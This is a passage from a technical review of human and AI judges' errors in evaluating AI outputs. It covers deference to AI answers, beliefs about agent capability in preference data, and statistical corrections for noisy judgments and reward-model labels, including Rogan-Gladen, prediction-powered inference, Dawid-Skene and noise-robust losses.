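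The main experiment gave people far more opportunity to check the answers. It used 48 questions on similar subjects, of which GPT-4 had answered 36 correctly. For each question, 106 paid freelancers read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 for that question. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. The two groups also did about equally well on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

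The lists may have failed because they weren't very good. Experts who examined the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the points would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Participants gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and again after doing their own research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

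Some of that reasoning is sound. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes one wrong answer in five. Someone who searches and finds no error should raise the probability that the AI is right from 75% to 79%, while someone who exposes an error should lower it to 0%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 63%. A rise instead suggests that participants expected their research to expose errors more reliably than it did, or that they counted support for minor claims as support for the conclusion. Recchia and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the effect confirmation bias.

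A small comparison group suggests that seeing the answer first may have replaced independent checking. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and their accuracy was also 73%. If they found the truth with probability k and otherwise guessed between the two options, k was 0.46. People who found the truth that often and otherwise deferred to GPT-4 would have reached about 86% accuracy, not 74%.

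Ten people are too few to settle the matter, especially as their scores ranged from 50% to 90% and the researchers didn't assign them to the group at random. The calculation also assumes that people could research the questions GPT-4 got wrong as easily as those it got right. If GPT-4's errors were on the most obscure questions, the combined accuracy would have been lower than 86% even without displacement.

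### Evidence, verdicts and the feeling of certainty

Assistance can raise k by making facts easier to check, or raise a by adding to the judge's trust. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of help from an AI fact-checking assistant on cases where the AI had low confidence in its verdict. When the assistant was right, raters who saw only the evidence and search results, without a verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the assistant was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference. Some other forms of help helped more than the evidence did when the assistant was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out.

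Evidence without a verdict therefore seems to help people check answers, while adding a verdict also gives them something to defer to. But the study divided cases by the assistant's final verdict, and a correct verdict can rest on misleading evidence, so the split doesn't exactly measure reliance on the evidence.

Other help makes judges more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and reported more confidence, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A developer who gave more weight to confident judgments would favour those made with the new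 interface, even though they weren't meaningfully more accurate. The interface could still be worth using because it saves time.

### Beliefs about what an AI agent can do

Trust can affect what a judge wants an AI system to do, as well as whether the judge believes its answers, because a good plan for a skilled agent may be a bad one for a clumsy agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a judge who expects the trained car to make mistakes has reason to prefer the longer one, even if the recorded drives on both roads ended safely.

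The usual preference model adds up the rewards in each recorded clip and assumes that people favour the clip with the higher total. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people instead value each action by what they believe the agent will do next. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the reward with each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation, given the judge's beliefs about the agent.

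They tested the idea with simulated driving videos. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, quickly in one and more cautiously in the other. The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded those who failed attention checks and analysed 46 in each group.

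People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If there were no ties, a random person from the crash group would prefer more caution than a random person from the safe group about 66% of the time. The control group didn't differ significantly from either group. The researchers used only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers may be different.

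The crash video may instead have made accidents more vivid and cautious driving more attractive in general, without changing beliefs about this particular car. Participants' written comments on the skills the car needed were more negative after the video, which suggests that their beliefs did change, but this doesn't show that the beliefs caused the preferences. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing participants one car crashing and asking about a different car, since general caution would carry over and beliefs about the first car shouldn't.

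A judge who marks down a fast drive because of an earlier crash makes a systematic error if the target is how well the car drove in the clip. But if the target is which behaviour the car should learn, the judge is right to consider the car's abilities, and the only error is a wrong belief about them.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated judges to estimate how much harm wrong beliefs do. An agent moved towards a goal across a grid with cliffs, and sometimes it moved at random. The judges' preferences depended on how often they thought the agent would move at random.

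| Agent's random moves | Average return if judges assume none | Average return if judges assume 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.47 |
| 10% | 3.11 | −0.32 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −4.14 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When judges trusted a capable agent too little, it learned to be more cautious than necessary and performed worse. A clumsy agent that they trusted too much learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result. But when 10% of the agent's moves were random, judges who assumed none were random did better than judges who assumed the correct 10%, whose agent had an average return of 1.47.

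Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges examples of the agent's current behaviour before they give preferences. The examples must be representative, since showing only successes would make judges trust the agent too much. Examples should work well for driving, because anyone can see a crash. They would be less useful for a chatbot that answers legal questions, because a judge who can't recognise a wrong answer won't learn from examples how often the chatbot is wrong.

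## Estimating how often judges are wrong

A developer needs to know a judge's sensitivity s and false positive rate f to work out from an approval rate how many outputs are correct. The developer can estimate these rates using gold labels, several judges who assess the same answers, or a second measurement whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Each source requires an assumption that the judgments can't confirm. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on AI judges, which can produce thousands of verdicts cheaply, but the algebra is the same for people.

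### Correcting an approval rate with gold labels

Suppose experts thoroughly check 200 answers that ordinary judges have already assessed. They find that 120 are correct, of which the judges approved 108, and 80 are incorrect, of which the judges approved 32. So s is 108/120 = 0.9 and f is 32/80 = 0.4. The approval rate equals f + (s − f) × share correct, and solving this for the share gives

true share = (approval rate − f) / (s − f)

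If the judges approve 70% of another 1,000 answers, the estimated share of correct ones is (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction assumes that s and f are the same for the new answers as for the labelled ones. If the new answers are more persuasive and f is really 0.5, the judges will approve 74% of them, and the correction will return 68% instead of the true 60%.

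Dividing by the discrimination gap also magnifies random error. A one-point error in the approval rate becomes a two-point error in the estimated share when the gap is 0.5, and a ten-point error when it is 0.1. The variance therefore grows as 1/(s − f)². Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula for it:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

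Here θ is the true share, q is the approval rate among M ordinary judgments, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers with gold labels. In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00021, 0.00027 and 0.00048. Their sum divided by 0.25 is 0.0038, so the standard error is 6.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 72%.

Collecting more ordinary judgments shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited judgments, the standard error would be 5.5 points, because the developer has estimated s and f from just 200 answers. If f were 0.65, which would halve the gap, the standard error with 1,000 judgments would be 11.9 points.

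### Combining a large cheap sample with a small trusted one

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judges' approval rate without estimating s and f. It subtracts the average amount by which the judgments overshoot the gold labels. In the labelled sample, judges approved 140 of 200 answers (70%) and experts found 120 correct (60%), so the judges overshot by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from the 70% approval rate in the large sample gives 60%.

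This method works whatever pattern the judges' errors follow. For example, judges may be lenient with long answers and harsh with short ones. But the labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers the developer wants to know about.

A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the share of correct answers in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = share correct in small sample + λ × (approval rate in large sample − approval rate in small sample)

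If judges approve more answers in the large sample than in the small one, the small sample probably happened to contain too many wrong answers, so the estimate should go up. The weight λ determines by how much, and the developer chooses it to make the variance as small as possible. In the example the best λ is about 0.48. The standard errors, with 200 gold labels and 1,000 further judgments, are:

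| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 6.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 3.0 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a worse estimate here than using the gold labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate s and f, and ignores their direct evidence about the share of correct answers. The tuned method uses both kinds of information, but the 1,000 ordinary judgments improve its estimate only about as much as 60 more gold labels would.

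Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no judgments, they showed that the tuned version of prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach.

The paper also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating visitors' votes as the truth and estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The judgments to be corrected came from two AI judges, whose discrimination gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With a tenth of the votes as gold labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction gave 90% intervals between 0.76 and 0.96 wide, which cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The tuned method's intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

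Each tenth contained only 41 to 49 votes. By the usual formula, those votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the AI judgments seem not to have narrowed the intervals. Judges with small gaps can narrow them only slightly, and estimating λ from so few labels adds some error.

### When calibration saves labels

With the Rogan-Gladen correction, a developer may be able to measure s and f once and use them for many AI systems, whereas prediction-powered inference generally needs new gold labels for each system. Choi and colleagues calculated whether, even for a single system, calibrating a judge needs fewer labels than having people check a random sample of the system's answers.

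For the judges in the running example, calibration needs about 2.4 times as many gold labels as direct checking to reach the same precision, even if ordinary judgments are free and unlimited. With better judges, for whom s is 0.95 and f is 0.1, calibration needs only about a third as many gold labels as direct checking.

Choi and colleagues had eight AI models answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, then had each model judge the answers of the other seven. Calibration needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, it saved labels in none of 56 pairs. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking needed 1.45 times as many labels as calibration.

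A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would also have been right about 81% of the time, with a discrimination gap of zero.

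Actual savings from a single use would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that AI judgments are free and that the developer can choose the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers to label. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the AI judgments, the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from 9 cents to $21.55. But a developer who could reuse the same error rates for ten systems would spread the calibration cost over all ten.

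Information that is easy to collect can also help a developer decide which answers people should check. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them, drawn from each group in proportion to its size. The typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The model was often overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimate, because the method uses confidence only to form the groups. Checking equal numbers from each group raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because many of the checks went to groups with few answers.

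### Error rates that don't carry over

Reusing a judge's error rates can produce an estimate that is wrong but looks certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the AI judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination gap of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

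| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting for judge error with the same error rates for every model made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Using separate rates for each model avoided a confident result in the wrong direction, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, and it overstated the lead.

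A developer can test whether the judge's gap differs between two systems, but the test requires gold labels for both, which removes much of the saving. Even when the test finds no clear difference, a correction that uses shared error rates can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the difference between the gaps could have been due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, but this correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

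When a developer chooses answers for gold labelling because they look difficult, the error rates measured on them don't describe the rest. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For responses to one neutral prompt, 67% of the flags were right in an audit that favoured difficult cases, but 96% were right in a balanced audit. The reference labels came from another AI model, so "right" here means that the scorer and that model agreed.

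Crayton also tried to correct the scorer separately for each prompt. The scorer had found 11.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that insisted the thing existed than after the neutral prompt. The Rogan-Gladen correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, but the 95% interval was wide, from −14.6 to +19.7, because there were only 48 labelled responses per prompt.

The correction fails completely if the judge never raises a flag. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic release check flagged none of 100 test conversations, whereas human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. To estimate how common defects are, the formula becomes

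true defect rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the flag rate is 0, the formula gives zero or a negative number for any check that detects defects more often than it raises false alarms. It gives 0/0 if the check detects nothing and raises no false alarms.

The release check flagged nothing because it covered only crashes and a few fixed tests. An AI judge also read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220, but the check did not use its notes. A flag rate of zero can therefore mean that there are no defects or that nothing is detecting them. To find out which, someone has to review conversations that the check passed.

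### Several judges and no gold labels

When gold labels are scarce, the pattern of agreement between judges can provide some of the missing information. The standard method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates the correct label of each answer and the judges' error rates together.

With two judges, there are four combinations of verdicts. Their frequencies must sum to 1, so the data give three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the share of correct answers and an s and an f for each judge. With three judges, there are eight combinations, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Three judges are therefore enough if they are better than chance and err independently, meaning that among correct answers, and likewise among incorrect answers, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

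The estimation alternates between two steps, the first of which uses the current guesses to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. Suppose the starting guess is that 60% of answers are correct and that each of three judges approves 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 40% of incorrect ones (f = 0.4). If two judges approve an answer and the third rejects it, the probability that the answer is correct and gets these verdicts is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.049. The probability that it is incorrect and gets them is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.038. The answer is correct with probability 0.049/(0.049 + 0.038), or about 56%. The same calculation gives 94% for an answer that all three approve.

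The second step uses these probabilities to update the guesses. The new share of correct answers is the average of these probabilities. A judge's new s is the sum of the probabilities over the answers that the judge approved, divided by the sum over all answers. The new f comes from the same calculation with the probabilities of being incorrect. The two steps then repeat with the new values until the numbers stop changing. A judge who often disagrees with the others gets worse estimated error rates, and so has less influence on the labels.

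*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this procedure to combine two AI classifiers of code comments, with starting values taken from 400 human labels. The outputs of two classifiers aren't enough to estimate their error rates, so the results must depend partly on those labels and on the study's prior assumptions about accuracy.

### Mistakes that judges share

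The independence assumption fails when judges believe the same false thing. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct and 400 are not. Of the incorrect ones, 100 repeat a popular myth, such as the claim that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. All three judges believe these myths and approve all 100 answers. On the other 900 answers, each judge errs independently 10% of the time. With unlimited data in these proportions, the Dawid-Skene estimates would be as follows:

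| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 60% | 70% |
| Each judge's s | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Each judge's f | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The model classifies nearly all the myths as correct answers because the judges approve them unanimously, as it predicts they would for correct answers. Its estimate of how often the judges approve false answers is therefore also low. Adding more judges who believe the same myths would raise the probability the model assigns to these wrong classifications.

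Partial overlap between judges causes errors too. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Judges A and C each have an s of 0.8 and an f of 0.2, and judge B is more accurate, with an s of 0.9 and an f of 0.1. A and C approve an answer and B rejects it. If all three err independently, the answer is correct with probability 64%. But if C always copies A, there are only two independent opinions, and the probability is 31%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A rule that assumes independence picks the wrong label even though it uses the right error rates for each judge.

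AI judges trained on similar text are likely to share misconceptions. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used a panel of language models to rate how exposed jobs are to AI, and warns that the ratings may partly repeat what people commonly write about AI. If all the models share an error, the panel's ratings alone cannot reveal it.

Human judges also share sources of error. Many are paid crowdworkers in the same managed system, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that working conditions there could shift their preferences. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its mistakes when they reviewed its suggested labels. A panel of AI enthusiasts would therefore tend to miss the same errors.

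### Repeated verdicts on the same answer

A developer can ask an AI judge for many verdicts on one answer, but those verdicts may be nearly identical. For *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) collected 52,500 judgments from seven AI judges. Each judge decided ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the correct answer, under three different prompts. The researchers treated human labels as the truth.

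If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, N verdicts contain as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.2, and no number of verdicts can be worth more than 1.25. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the test, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

On these data, a standard model that assumes independence produced 95% intervals for f that missed the value from the human labels in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. It also underestimated the judges' total error rate in every combination. The model counted ten identical approvals as ten separate pieces of evidence that an answer was correct, so it estimated that the judges hardly ever made mistakes.

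Zhang and Martinez used a beta-binomial model, in which each answer has its own chance of approval. These chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and average s for correct answers and f for incorrect ones. One extra parameter, ρ, sets how much they vary. Estimating ρ along with the error rates requires at least five verdicts per answer.

On the balanced test set, the new intervals for f contained the right value in 19 of 21 cases, but with an average width of 0.53 they were not very informative. In simulations where ρ was 0.75 or more, the model still underestimated the error rates. It also assumes that judges approve correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and it failed when judges did the opposite.

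The discrimination gap mattered most. When it was above 0.8, the model's estimates separated correct from incorrect answers very well, with an AUC of 0.96. When it was below 0.2, they did no better than chance. In three cases with a gap of about 0.16, gold labels for only 5% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 28.6 points to 3.0. Those labels didn't help identify which of the other answers were correct. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked labelled samples with about the right proportion of correct answers, which a developer couldn't do in advance.

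Zhang and Martinez tested the model only on AI judges. A developer could apply it to ten different people who each judge an answer once, but the assumed beta curve may not fit their verdicts. Under the model, some incorrect answers can receive almost unanimous approval, as the myths did, but how many depends on the shape of the curve. The developer also can't tell from the verdicts alone which unanimous approvals are mistakes.

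### A second measurement as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that helps separate real variation in a quantity from error in measuring it. The simplest example is a second, independent judgment of the same answer. Suppose J₁ = Q + e₁ and J₂ = Q + e₂, where the errors e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to true quality Q and to each other. The judgments vary together only because of Q, so their covariance equals the variance of Q, and the rest of the variance in J₁ is error.

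This can undo attenuation. In the example of the company that measures how much staff time better answers save, noise halved the estimated saving per point of quality from 10 minutes to 5. The instrumental estimate divides by the covariance of the two judgments, 4, instead of the variance of J₁, 8:

slope = cov(minutes, J₂) / cov(J₁, J₂) = 40/4 = 10

An instrument must predict the variable of interest and be independent of the hidden factor that distorts the analysis (*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, 2024). Here, J₂ must track quality, and its errors must be unrelated to those in J₁. If the errors have a covariance of 1, perhaps because both judges like long answers, the estimate falls to 40/5 = 8 minutes.

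With approve-or-reject verdicts, the method overestimates the difference between correct and incorrect answers even when the judges err independently. The estimate is the true difference divided by s − f, so it is twice the true difference when s − f is 0.5. The developer therefore still needs to know s − f.

Randomly varying how much time or help judges receive could provide a different kind of instrument. In the model of checking and guessing, judges verify an answer with probability k and otherwise approve it with probability a, so

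approval rate = k × share correct + (1 − k) × a

Suppose judges with two minutes per answer have a k of 0.5 and approve 70%, and judges with ten minutes have a k of 0.75 and approve 65%. The approval rate falls by 5 points as k rises by 0.25. Extending the line to a k of 1 gives 60%, which is the true share of correct answers. The developer can't work out k from the approval rates, but could estimate it by mixing in answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

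This design works only if the extra time or help changes k but not a. If it also makes judges more trusting, so that a rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the second group approves 67.5% and the line leads to 65% instead of 60%. Help may also fail to change k. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who received a list of points to investigate were no more accurate than people who didn't, so random assignment to that list would have been useless as an instrument. But in *EduPanel* (2026), people who rated teaching videos with AI help came closer to the reference scores than people who rated them without it. That study also planted errors in the AI's scores to see whether raters would follow them, which is a useful check on whether help increases trust as well as accuracy.

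No published study appears to have used an instrument to correct human judgments of AI outputs. The closest is *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which examined whether people expect an AI to make the same choices they would. People's choices between gambles, or about sharing money, are noisy measurements of what they want, so the study used each person's choices in related problems as instruments. The estimates rose in every case, as expected if noise had been shrinking them. However, the study corrected for noise in people's choices for themselves, not in their judgments of an AI's work.

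### Errors in the gold labels

Gold labels contain errors too, and corrections that rely on them carry those errors into the estimates. Suppose the expert who provides the labels recognises every correct answer but also accepts a fifth of the incorrect ones. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the expert labels 680 as correct. The effect on the ordinary judges' measured error rates depends on whether they and the expert wrongly accept the same answers.

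| Gold labels | Measured s | Measured f | Measured gap | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Expert's errors unrelated to judges' errors | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 68% |
| Expert accepts only wrong answers that judges also approve | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 68% |

In both faulty cases, the Rogan-Gladen correction returns the share of outputs that the expert would approve, not the share that is correct, and prediction-powered inference would do the same. Errors that the expert shares with the ordinary judges are harder to notice, because they make those judges look better than they are. A developer who sees a gap of 0.66 has less reason to suspect a problem than one who sees 0.44.

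If the expert's own error rates are known, the same formula removes the excess, giving (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.6. But someone has to measure those rates against a more reliable check. Choi and colleagues show that uncertainty about the rates carries over into the final estimate, however many answers the expert labels. They also say that without such a check, a single noisy label per answer isn't generally enough to determine the true share.

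Researchers who recheck human labels often find many mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed cases in which AI models disagreed with human annotators about the role of a passage in an argument. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 disagreements with o3-mini and 13 of 31 with GPT-4o. These are not overall error rates, because the researchers didn't recheck cases where the model and annotator agreed, and both could be wrong in those. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 crowdworker annotations from a text-evaluation task and judged only 45.3% correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test.

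Careful reviewers also miss defects. In the study of the ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations for defects. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common, and nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one person had overlooked. If the two missed defects independently and raised no false alarms, the first caught about 8 in 9 defective conversations and the second about 8 in 15, and together they missed only about one. If some defects are hard for everyone to spot, they missed more.

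Some gold labels record only one of several acceptable answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that a rater may find both "yes" and "no" acceptable but has to pick one. Its model separates the answers a rater would accept from the one the rater records. A developer who treats the recorded answer as the only correct one will count some reasonable verdicts by other judges as errors, and so underestimate the judges' discrimination gap.

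## Correcting a reward model for judgment error

A developer who knows how judges err can correct a reward model, not just an approval rate. Correcting the reward model is more ambitious because it scores every output separately and the policy then trains on those scores. However, many corrections barely change the policy's choices.

When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy that does best under a reward r produces each answer with a probability proportional to

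starting probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Take two answers that the starting model produces equally often, with a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5. The trained policy produces the better answer e² = 7.4 times as often as the other. If noise in the judgments halves the gap, the ratio drops to 2.7. Doubling all the rewards brings it back to 7.4, but so does halving β and leaving the rewards alone. Multiplying every reward by the same number therefore acts only like a change in how strongly the penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. The training algorithm GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread among answers to the same prompt, so there even the multiplication has no effect.

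The Rogan-Gladen correction is a rescaling of this kind if s and f are the same for all outputs. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.4, it turns predicted approval rates of 60%, 70% and 80% into chances of being correct of 40%, 60% and 80%, which keeps the outputs in the same order. The correction still matters when a developer needs real probabilities. For example, a developer who wants to keep only answers that are more likely right than wrong should set the cut-off at 65% approval, not 50%. It also matters when a developer adds up rewards for several qualities. If the discrimination gap is 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, the uncorrected sum gives helpfulness half the weight it should have relative to safety.

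A correction can change which output scores highest only if it treats outputs differently, for example by using a higher f for persuasive answers than for plain ones.

### A loss that is right on average

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when its predictions fit the labels badly. Let ℓ₁ be the loss on an output if that output is correct, and ℓ₀ the loss if it is incorrect. The developer knows only whether a judge approved. The aim is to find two replacement losses, A for approved outputs and R for rejected ones, that equal the true loss on average:

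s·A + (1 − s)·R = ℓ₁

f·A + (1 − f)·R = ℓ₀

The first equation covers correct outputs, which judges approve with probability s, and the second covers incorrect ones. Multiplying the first by 1 − f and the second by 1 − s, then subtracting, removes R. Removing A in a similar way gives R:

A = [(1 − f)·ℓ₁ − (1 − s)·ℓ₀] / (s − f)

R = [s·ℓ₀ − f·ℓ₁] / (s − f)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this loss in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). When s is 0.9 and f is 0.4, A is 1.2ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀ and R is 1.8ℓ₀ − 0.8ℓ₁. On average, the negative terms cancel the effect of the wrong labels. With unlimited data, a model that minimises this loss predicts the Rogan-Gladen estimate for each output.

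The loss is right only on average. If the model gives an approved output a 90% chance of being correct, ℓ₁ is 0.11 and ℓ₀ is 2.30, so A is −0.33, although a real loss can't be negative. A model flexible enough to memorise every label could lower this loss without limit by becoming ever more certain about each one. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantees get weaker as models become more flexible. The guarantees also require the developer to know both error rates, although Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by cross-validation in their experiments. On one artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods reached over 88% accuracy.

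The correction breaks down as the error rates, 1 − s and f, approach a sum of 1, because s − f then approaches zero. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.88, R becomes 45ℓ₀ − 44ℓ₁, so one stray rejection counts as much as 45 ordinary labels. In the bound on the model's error, the part due to limited data grows as 1/(s − f), so if s − f halves, we need about four times as many labels to keep that part the same size. Small errors in s or f also cause large errors in the estimated share of correct outputs. With s at 0.9 and an approval rate of 88%, an f of 0.80 implies that 80% of the outputs are correct, whereas an f of 0.85 implies 60%. When s equals f, the two equations have the same left-hand side and no useful solution.

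Comparisons are simpler because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that unequal error rates for the two positions then reduce to a single flip rate, r, so the denominator becomes 1 − 2r. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this version to direct preference optimization (DPO). Leaving out the division by 1 − 2r gives the same policy, since multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

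*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how much this correction helps when the developer knows the true flip rate. The researchers flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels and compared each resulting policy with one trained by DPO on the original labels. The policies won 40.7% of these comparisons on average without a correction and 45.3% with the corrected loss. Label smoothing, an alternative that was also set to the true flip rate, did worse than no correction, at 36.8%. Smoothing builds errors at rate r into training targets that already contain them, so it shrinks the reward gaps a second time. With r at 0.2, a true gap of 2 becomes 0.99 after the flips and 0.56 after smoothing.

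The paper's own method weights each comparison separately. Its win rate was 53.4% at the lowest flip rate and 55.1% at the highest. Undoing the flips perfectly should only bring the policy level with the one trained on the original labels, at about 50%, so the method must also help in some other way, perhaps by putting less weight on errors already in the original labels.

### Estimating error rates case by case

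Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, combined the corrected loss with separate error rates for every output. Their method is for approvals of single answers, such as likes and clicks, and doesn't yet cover comparisons. The researchers note that noisy labels alone generally can't determine such rates, so the method also needs a small set of clean labels. It works as follows:

1. A small network reads a language model's internal representation of an output and guesses s and f for that output.
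2. The method converts each noisy label into an estimate of the true one, (label − f)/(s − f), where approval is 1 and rejection is 0. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.4, an approval becomes 1.2 and a rejection becomes −0.8.
3. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, matches these converted examples to the clean ones. A match costs more when the labels differ and when the outputs have different representations.
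4. The network adjusts its guesses to lower the total cost. Once it has finished, the reward model trains on all the noisy labels with the corrected loss, using the estimated s and f for each output.

The third step compares outputs and labels together because a method that matched only the overall share of approvals could still assign those approvals to the wrong outputs.

Pan and colleagues turned the scores in three public datasets into yes-or-no labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. They then used R² to measure how well each reward model predicted unflipped test labels. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that predicts the average label for every output has an R² of 0.

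| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all outputs | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Case-by-case rates, older correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| SelectiveRM (no clean labels) | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (with clean labels) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

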